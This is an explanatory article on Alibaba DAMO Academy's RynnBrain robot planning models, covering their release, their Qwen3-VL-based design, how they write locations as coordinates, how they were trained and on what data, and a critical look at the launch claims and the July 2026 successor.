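# RynnBrain: Alibaba DAMO Academy's open foundation model for robots

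## What Alibaba released in February 2026

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots. DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, announced it on 10 February 2026 and put seven models online for anyone to download. *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report dated 17 February, describes the models' design, training and tests.

A RynnBrain model takes as input images or video from a robot's camera and a written question or instruction. It can answer questions about the scene, mark where things are in it, and write out the steps of a task. In its basic form, it does not move the robot, so another program has to do that.

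### Planning and motor control

A robot clearing a kitchen table has to solve two different problems. It has to work out what the request involves, such as which plates are dirty, where the dishwasher is, and whether somebody should empty the half-full glass first. It also has to grip each plate without dropping it, which takes a stream of small motor commands, corrected as the arm moves. Developers often use a separate model for each problem. A high-level model takes the camera images and the request and produces a plan. A low-level model, called a policy, takes one step of the plan at a time and produces the movement. If the policy is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, it is usually called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

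For example, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes two Google models that together control a robot as it sorts household waste into compost, recycling and rubbish. The planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, searches the web for the local recycling rules, identifies the objects on the table and decides which bin each belongs in. It then sends a plain-language instruction for each step to a VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, which moves the robot's arms. The planning model also estimates the task's progress and whether it has succeeded.

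The low-level part does not have to be a VLA. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) mentions two alternatives, a specialised grasping model and the robot's own hardware interface, which accepts commands directly.

The split helps make up for a weakness of VLAs, which learn largely from recordings of robots at work. Such recordings are scarce, so VLAs tend to cope badly with situations outside their training. A model first trained on general images and text has much broader knowledge. But Huang (2026) writes in *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, that such models have kept little record of what the camera showed earlier and have made mistakes about the physical world. DAMO presents RynnBrain as a remedy for both weaknesses. The company's researchers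 call it a "brain", and Chinese engineers commonly describe the arrangement as a "big brain" and a "small brain", the Chinese words for the cerebrum and the cerebellum.

RynnBrain belongs on the planning side. A robot that uses it can still fail with a perfect plan, if the policy drops the plate.

### Basic terms

A **vision-language model (VLM)** takes images or video with text and answers in text. Given a photograph of an open fridge and the question "Is there any milk left?", it might answer that there is half a carton in the door. An encoder turns the photograph into tokens, the small units that the model processes. A connecting layer called the projector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the tokens of the question. DAMO started from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose family of VLMs that Alibaba had already released,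 and trained it further on material relevant to robots. The result is an embodied foundation model. It is "embodied" because it is meant for a machine with a body, and a "foundation" because other developers can adapt it to their own tasks.

A model's size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so an 8B model has eight billion of them. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the whole network. A **mixture of experts (MoE)** divides part of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts rarely divide their work neatly by subject. The largest RynnBrain model, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It therefore needs far less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but the computer must still have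 room for all 30 billion parameters.

**Egocentric video** is filmed from the viewpoint of the person or robot that acts. Suppose someone washes up with a camera strapped to their forehead. When they turn to put a plate in the cupboard, the sink disappears from view, whereas a ceiling camera would show both the whole time. A robot with a camera in its head has the same limited view, so it can find its way back to the sink only by using earlier frames. DAMO uses the term spatiotemporal memory for recalling where things were and what happened from earlier frames and dialogue.

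**Grounding** means tying words to a place in an image or video, by a box, a point or a path. In an example from Byrne and Xia, the user gives Google's model a picture of a kitchen and asks it to point to the dish soap, the dish rack, the tap, the rice cooker and a unicorn, but to include only what is actually there. A correct answer has a pair of coordinates for each requested object in the picture and none for the unicorn. Software can then combine those coordinates with the robot's depth readings to work out where the soap is in the room. Requests can also be indirect. *RynnBrain1.1 9B*, Alibaba DAMO Academy's web page for one of the successor models of July 2026, has a sample request for a box around an appliance that heats food quickly. The model has to infer that a microwave, say, fits the description, and then find it.

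**Affordance.** An affordance is an action that an object allows, and an affordance point is where to apply that action, such as the handle of a kettle for lifting it. A box around the kettle does not show a robot where to grip it. In a longer example with a coffee machine, Byrne and Xia ask where the mug should go, where the coffee pod should go, and how the lid's handle should move to close the machine. The answer for the lid is eight points along a path that starts at the handle.

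**Post-training** is further training of the finished foundation model for one kind of task. DAMO made its specialised RynnBrain models this way. For example, the foundation model may already be able to identify a hallway, a sofa and a fridge. If developers then train it on written directions ("go past the sofa and stop at the fridge") paired with routes, it can learn to choose the next movement at each point.

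### The seven models

DAMO published the weights (the files of trained parameters) shortly before the announcement, though the exact day is a little uncertain. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub gives 9 February. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain* (2026), the model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives 2 February. Featherless' *RynnBrain-8B* (2026), a listing by a company that runs open models for customers, gives 29 January for the 8B model. The earlier dates may record when DAMO created the pages, before making them public.

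The launch collection contained three foundation models and four specialised ones:

| Model | Starting point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Foundation model |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Foundation model |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | Foundation model (mixture of experts) |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Spatial reasoning |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning how to handle objects |
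| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Planning how to handle objects |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Navigation from written directions |

"CoP" stands for chain-of-point, a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and marking places in the scene. Dang and colleagues say the models come in a range of sizes because users have different amounts of computing power. By May 2026, DAMO had also added a RynnBrain-4B, which appears in a later version of the model card, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 8B*.

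Featherless lists the 8B weights under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and required notices. DAMO also published its code for training and running the models, worked examples for developers, and a new test set, RynnBrain-Bench.

The table omits RynnBrain-VLA, a further specialised variant that Dang and colleagues say produces low-level robot actions directly. They also state that all model checkpoints (saved sets of weights) are public, but neither the February model card nor the later version with the 4B model lists RynnBrain-VLA. Alibaba's English announcement, written by Crystal Liu for the company's news site Alizila, names only the Plan, Nav and CoP variants. DAMO's July 2026 page for RynnBrain 1.1 reports trials of RynnBrain-VLA on real robots but offers only three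 foundation models.

DAMO does not seem to have released the weights of the one variant that controls a robot's movements. Outside researchers can download and test the planning models, but to check the results on robot control they would have to train their own comparable VLA from a foundation model.

### DAMO Academy and its earlier work

Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, set up DAMO Academy in 2017 to research technology that would raise productivity. The academy once covered many fields, but Huang reports that Alibaba has reorganised it several times in the past three years and narrowed its work to two areas, intelligence and computing. The computing side includes RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. The intelligence side includes medical AI, decision-making, video technology, genetics and embodied intelligence, which is RynnBrain's field.

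The academy had released other robotics projects before RynnBrain. WorldVLA combined a VLA with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. RynnEC, from August 2025, was a model for understanding a robot's surroundings, so its purpose was the closest to RynnBrain's. DAMO had also published RynnRCP, a protocol for connecting AI models to robots. The RynnBrain report lists 26 authors, the last of whom is Zhao Deli, head of the academy's embodied intelligence laboratory.

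### The two rivals that DAMO named

At the launch DAMO compared RynnBrain with two other planning models, one from Google and one from NVIDIA.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is the planning half of the Google pair described above; "ER" stands for embodied reasoning. Google released it in preview on 25 September 2025. Developers send it images and requests over the internet and receive its answers. They can also set how much it reasons before answering, which trades speed against accuracy. Parada reports that it had the highest combined score on 15 academic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google has since replaced it at the top of its range with a newer planning model, which Hansen and Xu present in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The newer model also leaves motor control to a separate VLA.

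Cosmos-Reason2, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, is a VLM for robots, self-driving vehicles and the analysis of video from places such as factories and city streets. It comes in 2B, 8B and 32B sizes, which developers can download and use commercially under NVIDIA's own licence. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B*, the company first released the model on 19 December 2025 and published an improved version on 10 March 2026, a month after DAMO made its comparison.

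According to the same page, NVIDIA built the 2B version on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which DAMO also used as the starting point for RynnBrain-2B. Comparing the two 2B models therefore largely shows what each company's further training added to the same Alibaba model.

### The claim at the launch

DAMO's main claim was that RynnBrain had set new records on 16 open benchmarks for embodied AI. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule.) *达摩院开源具身大脑基模RynnBrain,首次让机器人拥有时空记忆* (勃潺, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, gives the fullest version of the claim. The abilities it lists as tested include perceiving the surroundings, reasoning about objects, answering questions about first-person video, spatial reasoning and predicting paths. It ranks RynnBrain above both Cosmos-Reason2 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot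 ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) attributes the figure of 16 and the lead over Google's model to Alibaba.

DAMO also said that its 30B-A3B model, which has 3 billion active parameters, outperformed 72-billion-parameter models from elsewhere in the industry, allowing robots to move faster and more smoothly. It said too that RynnBrain gave robots spatiotemporal memory for the first time. *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to interrupt one task to do another. DAMO said that with RynnBrain, the robot can remember when and where it stopped and return to the first task after finishing the second.

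Alibaba's English announcement was more cautious. Liu wrote of leading results "across major benchmarks" without giving a number, and described RynnBrain's performance as "competitive with" that of the Google and NVIDIA models. The technical report gives yet another count, with results on 20 benchmarks for embodied AI and eight for general vision. The scores on those tests can show how far the launch claim holds.

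## How the model handles video, time and position

Dang and colleagues built RynnBrain on Qwen3-VL. They kept its vision encoder, projector and language model, but changed the training data, the answer format and how the training ran. RynnBrain's handling of video comes largely from the base model, which Alibaba's Qwen Team built and described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

### From a camera frame to tokens

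The vision encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes a set of numbers, called features, for each patch. Qwen3-VL's encoder is a further-trained version of SigLIP-2, a vision model. It has about 400 million parameters, or 300 million in the smallest versions of Qwen3-VL. It accepts pictures of different sizes and shapes, and a larger picture produces more features.

The projector, which the Qwen Team calls a merger, combines each two-by-two block of features into one token. Each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a 1920-by-1080 picture becomes about 2,000 tokens. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, basing each token on everything that came before.

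The last layer of a vision encoder tends to capture whole objects better than edges and textures, so fine detail can get lost. Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack to keep more of it. DeepStack takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and passes each set through its own merger. It then adds the results to the visual tokens inside the first three layers of the language model. This doesn't lengthen the input, because DeepStack adds the features to existing tokens.

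*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL lost only about one point on TempCompass when DeepStack was switched off. TempCompass tests whether a model can follow the order, speed and direction of events in a video. The result has little bearing on fine visual detail, which is DeepStack's main purpose. A robot that has to find a small button may depend on DeepStack more.

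### Position and time

After a picture is turned into a string of tokens, Qwen3-VL uses a version of rotary position embedding (RoPE) to give the language model each token's position. Inside the model, a token is a long list of numbers. RoPE treats each pair of numbers as an arrow on a flat surface and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are.

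The arrows turn at different speeds. Fast arrows separate close neighbours well, but they soon complete a full turn, after which distant positions look alike. Slow arrows hardly move between neighbours but are useful over long distances.

A video token has a position in time, one along the frame's height and one along its width. An earlier Qwen model gave each position its own block of pairs, a scheme called MRoPE (multimodal RoPE). With twelve pairs ordered from fast to slow, time would get pairs 1 to 4, height 5 to 8 and width 9 to 12. Time would then have only fast pairs, which is a handicap in a long video. **Interleaved MRoPE** assigns the pairs in turn, so time gets pairs 1, 4, 7 and 10, height gets 2, 5, 8 and 11, and width gets the rest. Each position then has both fast and slow pairs. The Qwen Team adopted this scheme because studies had found that the older one worsened results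 on long videos.

These positions give the order of the frames, but a model may also need the number of seconds between them. Qwen2.5-VL, the previous version, tied the time position to actual time in the video. This produced very large, widely spaced position numbers for long videos and required training videos at many frame rates. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team put the time into the input as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, which uses some extra tokens.

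RynnBrain represents a visual input as a sequence of frames, I₁ to I_T, and treats a still image as a video with one frame (T = 1). The software picks video frames at regular intervals, and the model attaches a time position to the tokens of each frame. Because images and videos have the same form, the model can learn from photographs how to find a kettle and use the same skill on video.

RynnBrain's questions and answers identify a moment by its frame number rather than its time in seconds. At two frames a second, frame 82 comes 41 seconds after frame 0. A program that uses the answers therefore has to know how the frames were chosen.

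### Locations written as text

When RynnBrain marks something in a scene, it writes the location as part of its answer. A pair of tags, similar to those in a web page, shows what kind of location it is. Between the tags are the number of a frame and one or more pairs of coordinates:

| Kind of location | Coordinates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two opposite corners of a box | A kettle |
| Area | Several points | Free space on a worktop |
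| Affordance | One point | The kettle's handle |
| Trajectory | Up to ten points, in order | The path of a cupboard door as it opens |
| Grasp pose | Four corners of a rotated rectangle | The position and angle of a gripper |

For a video, the model first chooses a frame that shows the target clearly or, for a trajectory, the frame in which the movement starts. It then gives the frame number and the coordinates within that frame. For a single image, it leaves out the frame number. The February models give grasp poses only for single images.

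All coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the picture. Suppose a picture is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, and a cupboard handle is 1344 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The handle's horizontal coordinate is 1344 ÷ 1920 × 1000 = 700, and its vertical coordinate is 540 ÷ 1080 × 1000 = 500. The model's answer contains an affordance tag, the frame number and the pair (700, 500). The robot's software reverses the calculation to convert the pair back to pixels. One step on the scale equals 1.92 pixels horizontally and 1.08 pixels vertically, so rounding moves the point by less than a pixel in either direction.

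This format lets the model locate objects by predicting the next token, as a language model already does. The model picks "700" from a limited set of possibilities, much as it picks a word. It needs no separate component for detecting objects, and it can put locations in the middle of a sentence. For example, it can write a plan for the robot to pick up a cup, marked with a box, and place it on a spot marked with a point.

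Users can put locations into their questions in the same way. In one of DAMO's examples, the user marks an object with a frame number and a box and asks what it is made of, and the model answers that it is wood and fabric. In another, the user marks one object in frame 0 and a second in frame 2 and asks how far apart they are. The model answers 1.02 metres. To answer such a question, it has to combine views from different moments.

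Dang and colleagues say that ordinary VLMs treat spatial quantities as free text, whereas RynnBrain uses coordinate tokens. The contrast is weaker with their base model, Qwen3-VL. The Qwen Team had already trained it to write boxes and points on a scale from 0 to 1000, because that scale works better for images of different sizes and shapes. RynnBrain is more distinctive in joining the coordinates to a frame number, so that one answer gives both a time and a place.

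### What the memory consists of

The model's spatiotemporal memory, as DAMO calls it, is in practice the earlier frames still in its context, the sequence of tokens it can use when it writes an answer. Suppose a robot's camera passed a pair of scissors thirty seconds ago and someone now asks where they are. The frame showing the scissors is still in the context, so the model can give the frame's number and draw a box around them.

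The model has no separate store for a map of the room or a list of objects, and using it does not change its weights. When the robot's software starts a new session or removes old frames to free space, the model loses the information in those frames unless another program has saved it. Earlier dialogue turns can serve as memory in the same way, and RynnBrain-Plan relies on them.

The amount of video in the context is also limited. For the benchmark tests, Dang and colleagues sampled two frames a second up to a maximum of 512 frames, which covers a little over four minutes. With a longer video, the software spreads the 512 frames evenly across it. A ten-minute video has one frame about every 1.2 seconds, and an hour-long video has one about every seven seconds. If someone in the hour-long video takes three seconds to drop their keys into a drawer, the model may never receive a frame that shows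 it.

Long videos lose sharpness too. The test settings allow about 25 million pixels for a whole video, compared with almost 17 million for a single image. With 512 frames, the video limit works out to about 49,000 pixels per frame, equivalent to a 256×192 picture. A widescreen frame 1920 pixels wide has to shrink to fewer than 300 pixels wide, so each remaining pixel covers the width of six or seven original ones. This loss of detail limits precision in a long video much more than the coordinate scale does.

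These are test settings, and developers can choose others. Qwen3-VL accepts about 256,000 tokens, and the Qwen Team trained it on videos up to two hours long. But using more frames usually leaves fewer tokens for each. When DAMO trained the specialised navigation and spatial reasoning models, it allowed up to 2,048 frames, or 17 minutes of video, within a context of 16,384 tokens. A full-length video would get at most eight tokens per frame, and fewer once the question is included.

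The Deep News article *Alibaba's New Move in Embodied AI Aims for Deep Environmental Understanding* (2026) repeated the launch claim that RynnBrain was the first model to give robots such memory. This is hard to defend if memory means using earlier frames, because Qwen3-VL could already answer questions about long videos and locate objects and events in them. DAMO also based the training format of its navigation model on StreamVLN, a 2025 system that chooses a robot's next movement from a running history of images and actions.

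Dang and colleagues make the narrower, more plausible claim that earlier embodied models often reasoned about space from still images, whereas RynnBrain can mark objects, areas and paths anywhere in the video it has received. In Alibaba's English announcement, Liu claimed "precise spatiotemporal understanding" but did not say it was a first.

Alibaba's launch example of an interrupted task fits this kind of memory only if the interruption is short. If the robot leaves the first task for half an hour, the frames that show where it stopped must still be in the context, or other software must have kept a record. DAMO's researchers seem to think more is needed. Dang and colleagues expect future robots to have memory modules separate from the "brain". *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the July successor, lists long-term memory among the things still to add.

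### Training on answers of very different lengths

DAMO trained RynnBrain on the standard objective for language models. For each training example, there is a visual input V and a recorded answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_L. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V)

The model receives the images and the correct answer up to a given token, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct one a probability of 90 per cent, the loss for that token is about 0.1, compared with 2.3 at 10 per cent. The sum covers every token of the answer, whether word or coordinate.

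The formula doesn't measure distance. If the recorded coordinate is 700, an answer of 702 gets no credit for being close, although the gripper might succeed just as well there. The model has to learn from many examples that nearby numbers mean nearby places. When DAMO later trained RynnBrain-CoP by reinforcement learning, it used rewards for paths and affordance points that depend on distance.

The training examples range from a single photograph with a short answer to a long video with a detailed description. Many processors work on each batch at the same time, and all of them have to finish before the next batch can start. If one processor gets several long videos, the others sit idle.

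DAMO solved this by sharing out the examples by length. The software estimates each example's length from the image sizes and the amount of text, then sorts the batch from longest to shortest. It assigns the examples one at a time, each to the processor with the least work so far. Suppose two processors share six examples of 8,000, 7,000, 6,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens. If one processor gets the first three, it has 21,000 tokens to process and the other has 6,000. With DAMO's method, one gets 14,000 and the other 13,000, so the batch takes about a third less time if the work is proportional to length. The software does this while it loads the data, so nobody has to reorganise the dataset beforehand.

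The processors now have different numbers of examples and tokens, which complicates calculating the average loss. The usual method adds up the loss of all tokens in the batch and divides by the number of tokens, so the processors first have to exchange their token counts, which takes time. Dang and colleagues instead averaged the loss within each example and then across examples. The processors don't need to exchange counts for this, because they know the number of examples per batch in advance (512 for the 2B model and 1,024 for the two larger ones).

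The change also affects what the model learns. Suppose a batch has two answers. One is a location of 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 per token, and the other is a description of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1. The two methods give:

- **Per-token average:** (10 × 2 + 1,000 × 1) ÷ 1,010 = 1.01
- **Per-sample average:** (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5

The location has about 1 per cent of the weight in the per-token average, so the model could do badly on it with almost no effect on the total. It has half the weight in the per-sample average. Per-sample averaging therefore makes short location answers count for much more, which suits a model whose main purpose is to tell robots where things are. But it also makes each token of a long explanation count for less.

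The Qwen Team had moved in the opposite direction, replacing a per-sample loss with one based on the square root of the length to balance text against images and video. If an answer's weight is proportional to the square root of its length, the location in the example has about 9 per cent of the weight. DAMO justifies its own choice by speed and reports no test of its effect on accuracy. Besides the new training data, DAMO's weighting could account for part of RynnBrain's improvement over Qwen3-VL in locating things.

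Dang and colleagues report that load balancing and the new loss together doubled training efficiency. A gain of that size is believable, since Yao and colleagues (2025) reported in *OmniBal* that a related system made training another vision-language model about 1.8 times as fast. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the OmniBal system also balanced memory use and the division of the model among processors. Both gains depend on how uneven the examples were to begin with.

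### What changed in RynnBrain 1.1

Alibaba DAMO Academy released the weights of RynnBrain 1.1 on 16 July 2026. The new models start from Qwen3.5, a later Alibaba family, and come in sizes of 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B. The largest is again a mixture of experts, with about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters active for each token. Li and colleagues kept DeepStack, Interleaved MRoPE, the scale from 0 to 1000, the load balancing and the per-sample loss. They added 3D boxes and contact points as answer types to make the output more useful for handling objects.

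**3D boxes.** A 3D box shows how far away an object is and which way it faces, which a box on a picture does not. For 3D grounding, the model receives one image, a description of the object and the camera's intrinsics, which are numbers such as the focal length that relate pixels to directions in space. It outputs nine numbers: three for the position of the box's centre relative to the camera, three for its width, length and height, and three for its rotation. Positions and sizes are in metres and angles in radians, and the model writes them all as whole numbers on a fixed scale. Only the 2B and 9B models were trained for 3D grounding.

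Distance is difficult to judge from a single image. A carton 30 centimetres wide and one metre away looks as wide in the image as a carton 60 centimetres wide and two metres away. The camera's intrinsics are not enough to tell them apart, so the model has to use what it has learned about the usual sizes of objects and about the rest of the scene.

Li and colleagues tested the models on SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes, and compared the scores with those of other companies' models:

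| Model | AP@15 on SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 48.3 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 41.12 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 34.28 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32.5 |

AP stands for average precision, a score that rises when a model finds more of the objects and adds fewer false ones. The "15" means that a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 15 per cent of the total space the two cover. This standard is lenient, since a box of exactly the right size and rotation can be off by almost three-quarters of its own length and still pass. That may be enough for a robot to locate a table roughly, but it is far too imprecise for picking up a cup.

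The 9B model is still seven points behind Google's. Google's model here appears to be the original Gemini Robotics-ER, since Li and colleagues name version 1.5 separately in their other tests. The two general-purpose models that RynnBrain 1.1-2B narrowly beats are also older.

On a second test, WildDet3D-Bench, the 2B model scored 17.36 and the 9B model 23.44, slightly above the 22.6 of WildDet3D, a specialised detector. DAMO had trained its models on a large dataset from the same WildDet3D project, so the test may resemble their training data more than a new home or factory would. Alibaba's Qwen Team had also already trained Qwen3-VL to produce boxes in this nine-number format from single images, so the scores do not show how much of the ability came from DAMO's additional training.

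**Contact points.** The February models described a grasp by the four corners of a rectangle, which takes eight numbers. RynnBrain 1.1 uses three: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the midpoint between the gripper's fingers, and the angle of the line joining them.

Li and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Most objects can be grasped in more than one way, so there is no single correct rectangle. The rectangle's size also depends on the gripper and on the habits of whoever labelled the data, whereas anyone can check the edges of a box around an object. Developers usually score a rectangle by its overlap with a recorded one, which can penalise a good grasp. If the recorded grasp is at the middle of a pen and the model chooses a place nearer the end, the rectangles may not overlap at all, even though the robot would pick up the pen easily. The model also has to produce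 eight consistent numbers to form a rectangle, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The shorter format solves the last of these problems and removes the dependence on the rectangle's size. It does not fully solve the first, because training still compares the model's answer with one recorded grasp at a time. It also leaves more to the low-level policy, which has to determine the distance to the object, the direction of approach, how far to open the gripper, and whether the arm can get there without hitting anything.

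Contact points have no standard score, because measuring the distance from one recorded point would again penalise good alternatives. Li and colleagues therefore show examples instead. In these, the 9B model chooses the handle of a mug and changes its choice when the mug is upside down. A fairer test would be to count how many grasps a robot completes on the same objects with the old format and with the new one.

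## What the model was trained on

Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain on 19.89 million samples, or training examples, in four groups. The table shows how many belong to each kind of task, with examples based on DAMO's demonstrations:

| Group | Task | Example | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vision | Images and videos of all kinds | Describe this video | 4.80 |
| Cognition | Objects | What is this object made of? | 1.10 |
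| | Space | How far is the telephone from the door? | 2.50 |
| | Counting | How many bins are in the room? | 0.30 |
| | Scene text | What brand is the sponge? | 1.00 |
| | Egocentric tasks | Where did I put the steel container? | 2.77 |
| Localisation | Objects | Find the adapter for the black notebook | 1.20 |
| | Areas | Mark the floor between the two sofas | 3.37 |
| | Affordances | Press the C key on the keyboard | 1.13 |
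| | Paths | Open the second yellow cabinet door | 0.56 |
| | Grasps | How should the gripper hold this bottle? | 1.00 |
| Planning | Handling objects | Tidy up the sink | 0.16 |

A model trained only on robot tasks tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, so DAMO took about a quarter of the samples from public collections of general images and videos. Cognition and localisation together make up three-quarters of the samples, and planning makes up only 0.8 per cent.

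Going by the figures in the technical report's text, DAMO produced about 4.6 million of the samples itself, a little under a quarter of the total. This count excludes planning samples, for which the report gives no breakdown. Most of the remaining samples came from datasets that other groups had published. For the egocentric task data, for example, DAMO combined seven such datasets and removed videos shorter than three seconds. Some of these datasets, such as EgoTaskQA, have the same names as benchmarks that DAMO later used to test the model.

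### From home video to a distance in metres

A person can easily point out a telephone in a video, but would struggle to say that it is 3.5 metres from the door. DAMO calculated such answers from 3D reconstructions of indoor scenes, using videos and images that it had collected itself. For a video, the process has five steps:

1. MASt3R-SLAM, a program that builds 3D maps from ordinary video, compares views of the room from different positions. It produces a point cloud, which is a large set of points on the visible surfaces, and works out the camera's position and direction in each frame.
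2. The software projects the outlines of objects from the frames into the point cloud. This separates the points that belong to the door from those that belong to the telephone.
3. A method called RANSAC finds the floor. It picks a few points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to that plane. After many attempts, it keeps the plane with the most points.
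4. The software turns the whole scene so that the floor is level. Heights then mean the same thing in every room.
5. The software fills in question templates with the names of objects and calculates the answers from the points.

One of DAMO's example questions is how far a door is from a telephone, measured between their closest points. If those points were at (0, 0, 1) and (2.1, 2.8, 1) in metres, they would be at the same height, and the distance would be √(2.1² + 2.8²) = 3.5 metres, the answer given in the example. Other templates are for questions about heights and relative positions.

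One reconstruction can be used to create many questions. A room with ten objects, for example, has 45 pairs, and each pair allows a question about the distance between the two objects. DAMO obtained 855,000 samples from videos and 272,000 from single images in this way, and took the rest of the spatial data from three public datasets.

The accuracy of the answers depends on the reconstruction, for which MASt3R-SLAM has to estimate the scale of the scene. If it makes a room 10 per cent too large, the answer will put the telephone 3.85 metres from the door instead of 3.5, and every other distance in the room will be too large by the same proportion. Dang and colleagues give no error estimate for these answers and describe no human check of them.

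### Questions about objects

For questions about individual objects, DAMO used several AI models in sequence. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba VLM, lists the objects in an indoor video. Grounding DINO 1.5, which detects objects from text descriptions, then draws boxes around these objects in selected frames. Meta's SAM2 uses the boxes to trace each object's outline and follow it through the video.

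DAMO kept at most two objects of each category per video. Without this limit, a dining room with eight chairs would produce mostly questions about chairs. Qwen2.5-VL then wrote questions and answers about the remaining objects, including their colour, shape, function and position. Each question marks its object with a box. Finally, people filtered the results, leaving 712,000 samples.

RynnBrain therefore learned partly from the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, an older Qwen model. Human filtering was the main protection against that model's mistakes, but it could only remove wrong answers, not add objects the model had missed. Unusual objects are therefore probably underrepresented in the training data, although a robot in a real home will encounter many of them.

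DAMO used the same detection and tracking steps for 300,000 samples in which the model has to find an object itself. DAMO generated the object descriptions with Qwen3, Alibaba's language model. Some give the object's category or position, while others require an inference, like the request for the notebook's adapter. People filtered these samples too.

### Human annotators and other companies' models

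DAMO tried to use human labour only for decisions that its software could not make reliably, such as marking places in video. A language model wrote an instruction for each short video segment, and a person marked the correct answer. Annotators did this for 6,000 segments per category (areas, affordances and paths).

These numbers are small beside DAMO's still-image data, which include 448,000 samples for areas, 476,000 for affordances and 507,000 for paths. For areas, Dang and colleagues also added 222,000 video samples from Molmo2, a public dataset. They mention no such addition for affordances and paths, where the 6,000 segments make up about 1 per cent of the samples they describe. They say less about how much of the still-image work people did by hand.

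RynnBrain must therefore have learned where to hold a kettle mainly from photographs, even though DAMO presents marking places anywhere in a video as one of the model's main strengths. The model could still learn to choose the right frame through other tasks, such as finding objects and reading text.

The text-reading data required the most detailed annotation. DAMO took first-person videos from the public collections Ego4D, Charades-Ego and EPIC-KITCHENS and used a program called GoMatching to detect text in them. It then cut the videos into 85,324 clips of 3 to 15 seconds. For each clip, annotators recorded the frame in which the text first appears, the frame in which it is clearest, its wording and its outline.

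OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used this information to write 256,000 questions that someone might ask during a task. In one of DAMO's demonstrations, for example, the user asks which brand of sponge to use for cleaning up, and the answer is on the packaging. DAMO removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Templates supplied another 722,000 questions, such as what is written on a sign or when it appears. In about 85,000 of the samples, the model must mark where the text is instead of answering in words.

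DAMO prepared separate data for the specialised models, including hand-marked reasoning examples for RynnBrain-CoP and simulated routes for RynnBrain-Nav.

### A planning sample

The planning data come from two public collections of robot recordings, AgibotWorld Alpha and Open X-Embodiment, and from DAMO's RynnBrain-Planning. An in-house model divided long tasks into sub-tasks in chronological order, and people checked the result. DAMO also added boxes, placement areas and affordance points to randomly chosen frames.

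Dang and colleagues write each sample as (V, Q, M). V stands for the frames before the current step, Q for the overall request and M for the sub-task to carry out now. Their example of a request is to tidy up the sink. A complete sample might look like this, with an invented answer in DAMO's format:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Frames so far (V) | Frames 0 to 24 from the robot's camera |
| Request (Q) | Please help me tidy up the sink. |
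| Sub-task (M) | Pick up the mug (box in frame 24, from (412, 530) to (498, 655)) by its handle (affordance point in frame 24 at (490, 590)) and place it on the drying rack (area point in frame 24 at (720, 480)). |

The answer must be one complete sentence that includes the locations. A planning answer needs only one point for the placement area, while the separate area task uses several.

The sample contains only the next sub-task. A later sample from the same recording would add frames showing the mug already on the rack, and its answer would be the following step. The model has to infer from the frames how much of the job the robot has done.

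If DAMO drew evenly from all the data, an average batch of 1,024 samples contained about eight planning samples. The training loss was averaged per sample, which gives every sample the same weight, so planning had only 0.8 per cent of the weight.

The small share of planning data matters less for the locations in a plan than for the choice of steps. The 7.26 million localisation samples already train the model to mark a mug, its handle and a free space on the rack. The base model's general knowledge should help it decide whether to move the mug or empty it first. The public question sets about robot tasks in the cognition group, such as RoboVQA, may also help. Dang and colleagues report no experiment with a larger share of planning data, so it is unclear whether that would have produced better plans. They did give RynnBrain-Plan extra training for long tasks.

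### Additions for RynnBrain 1.1

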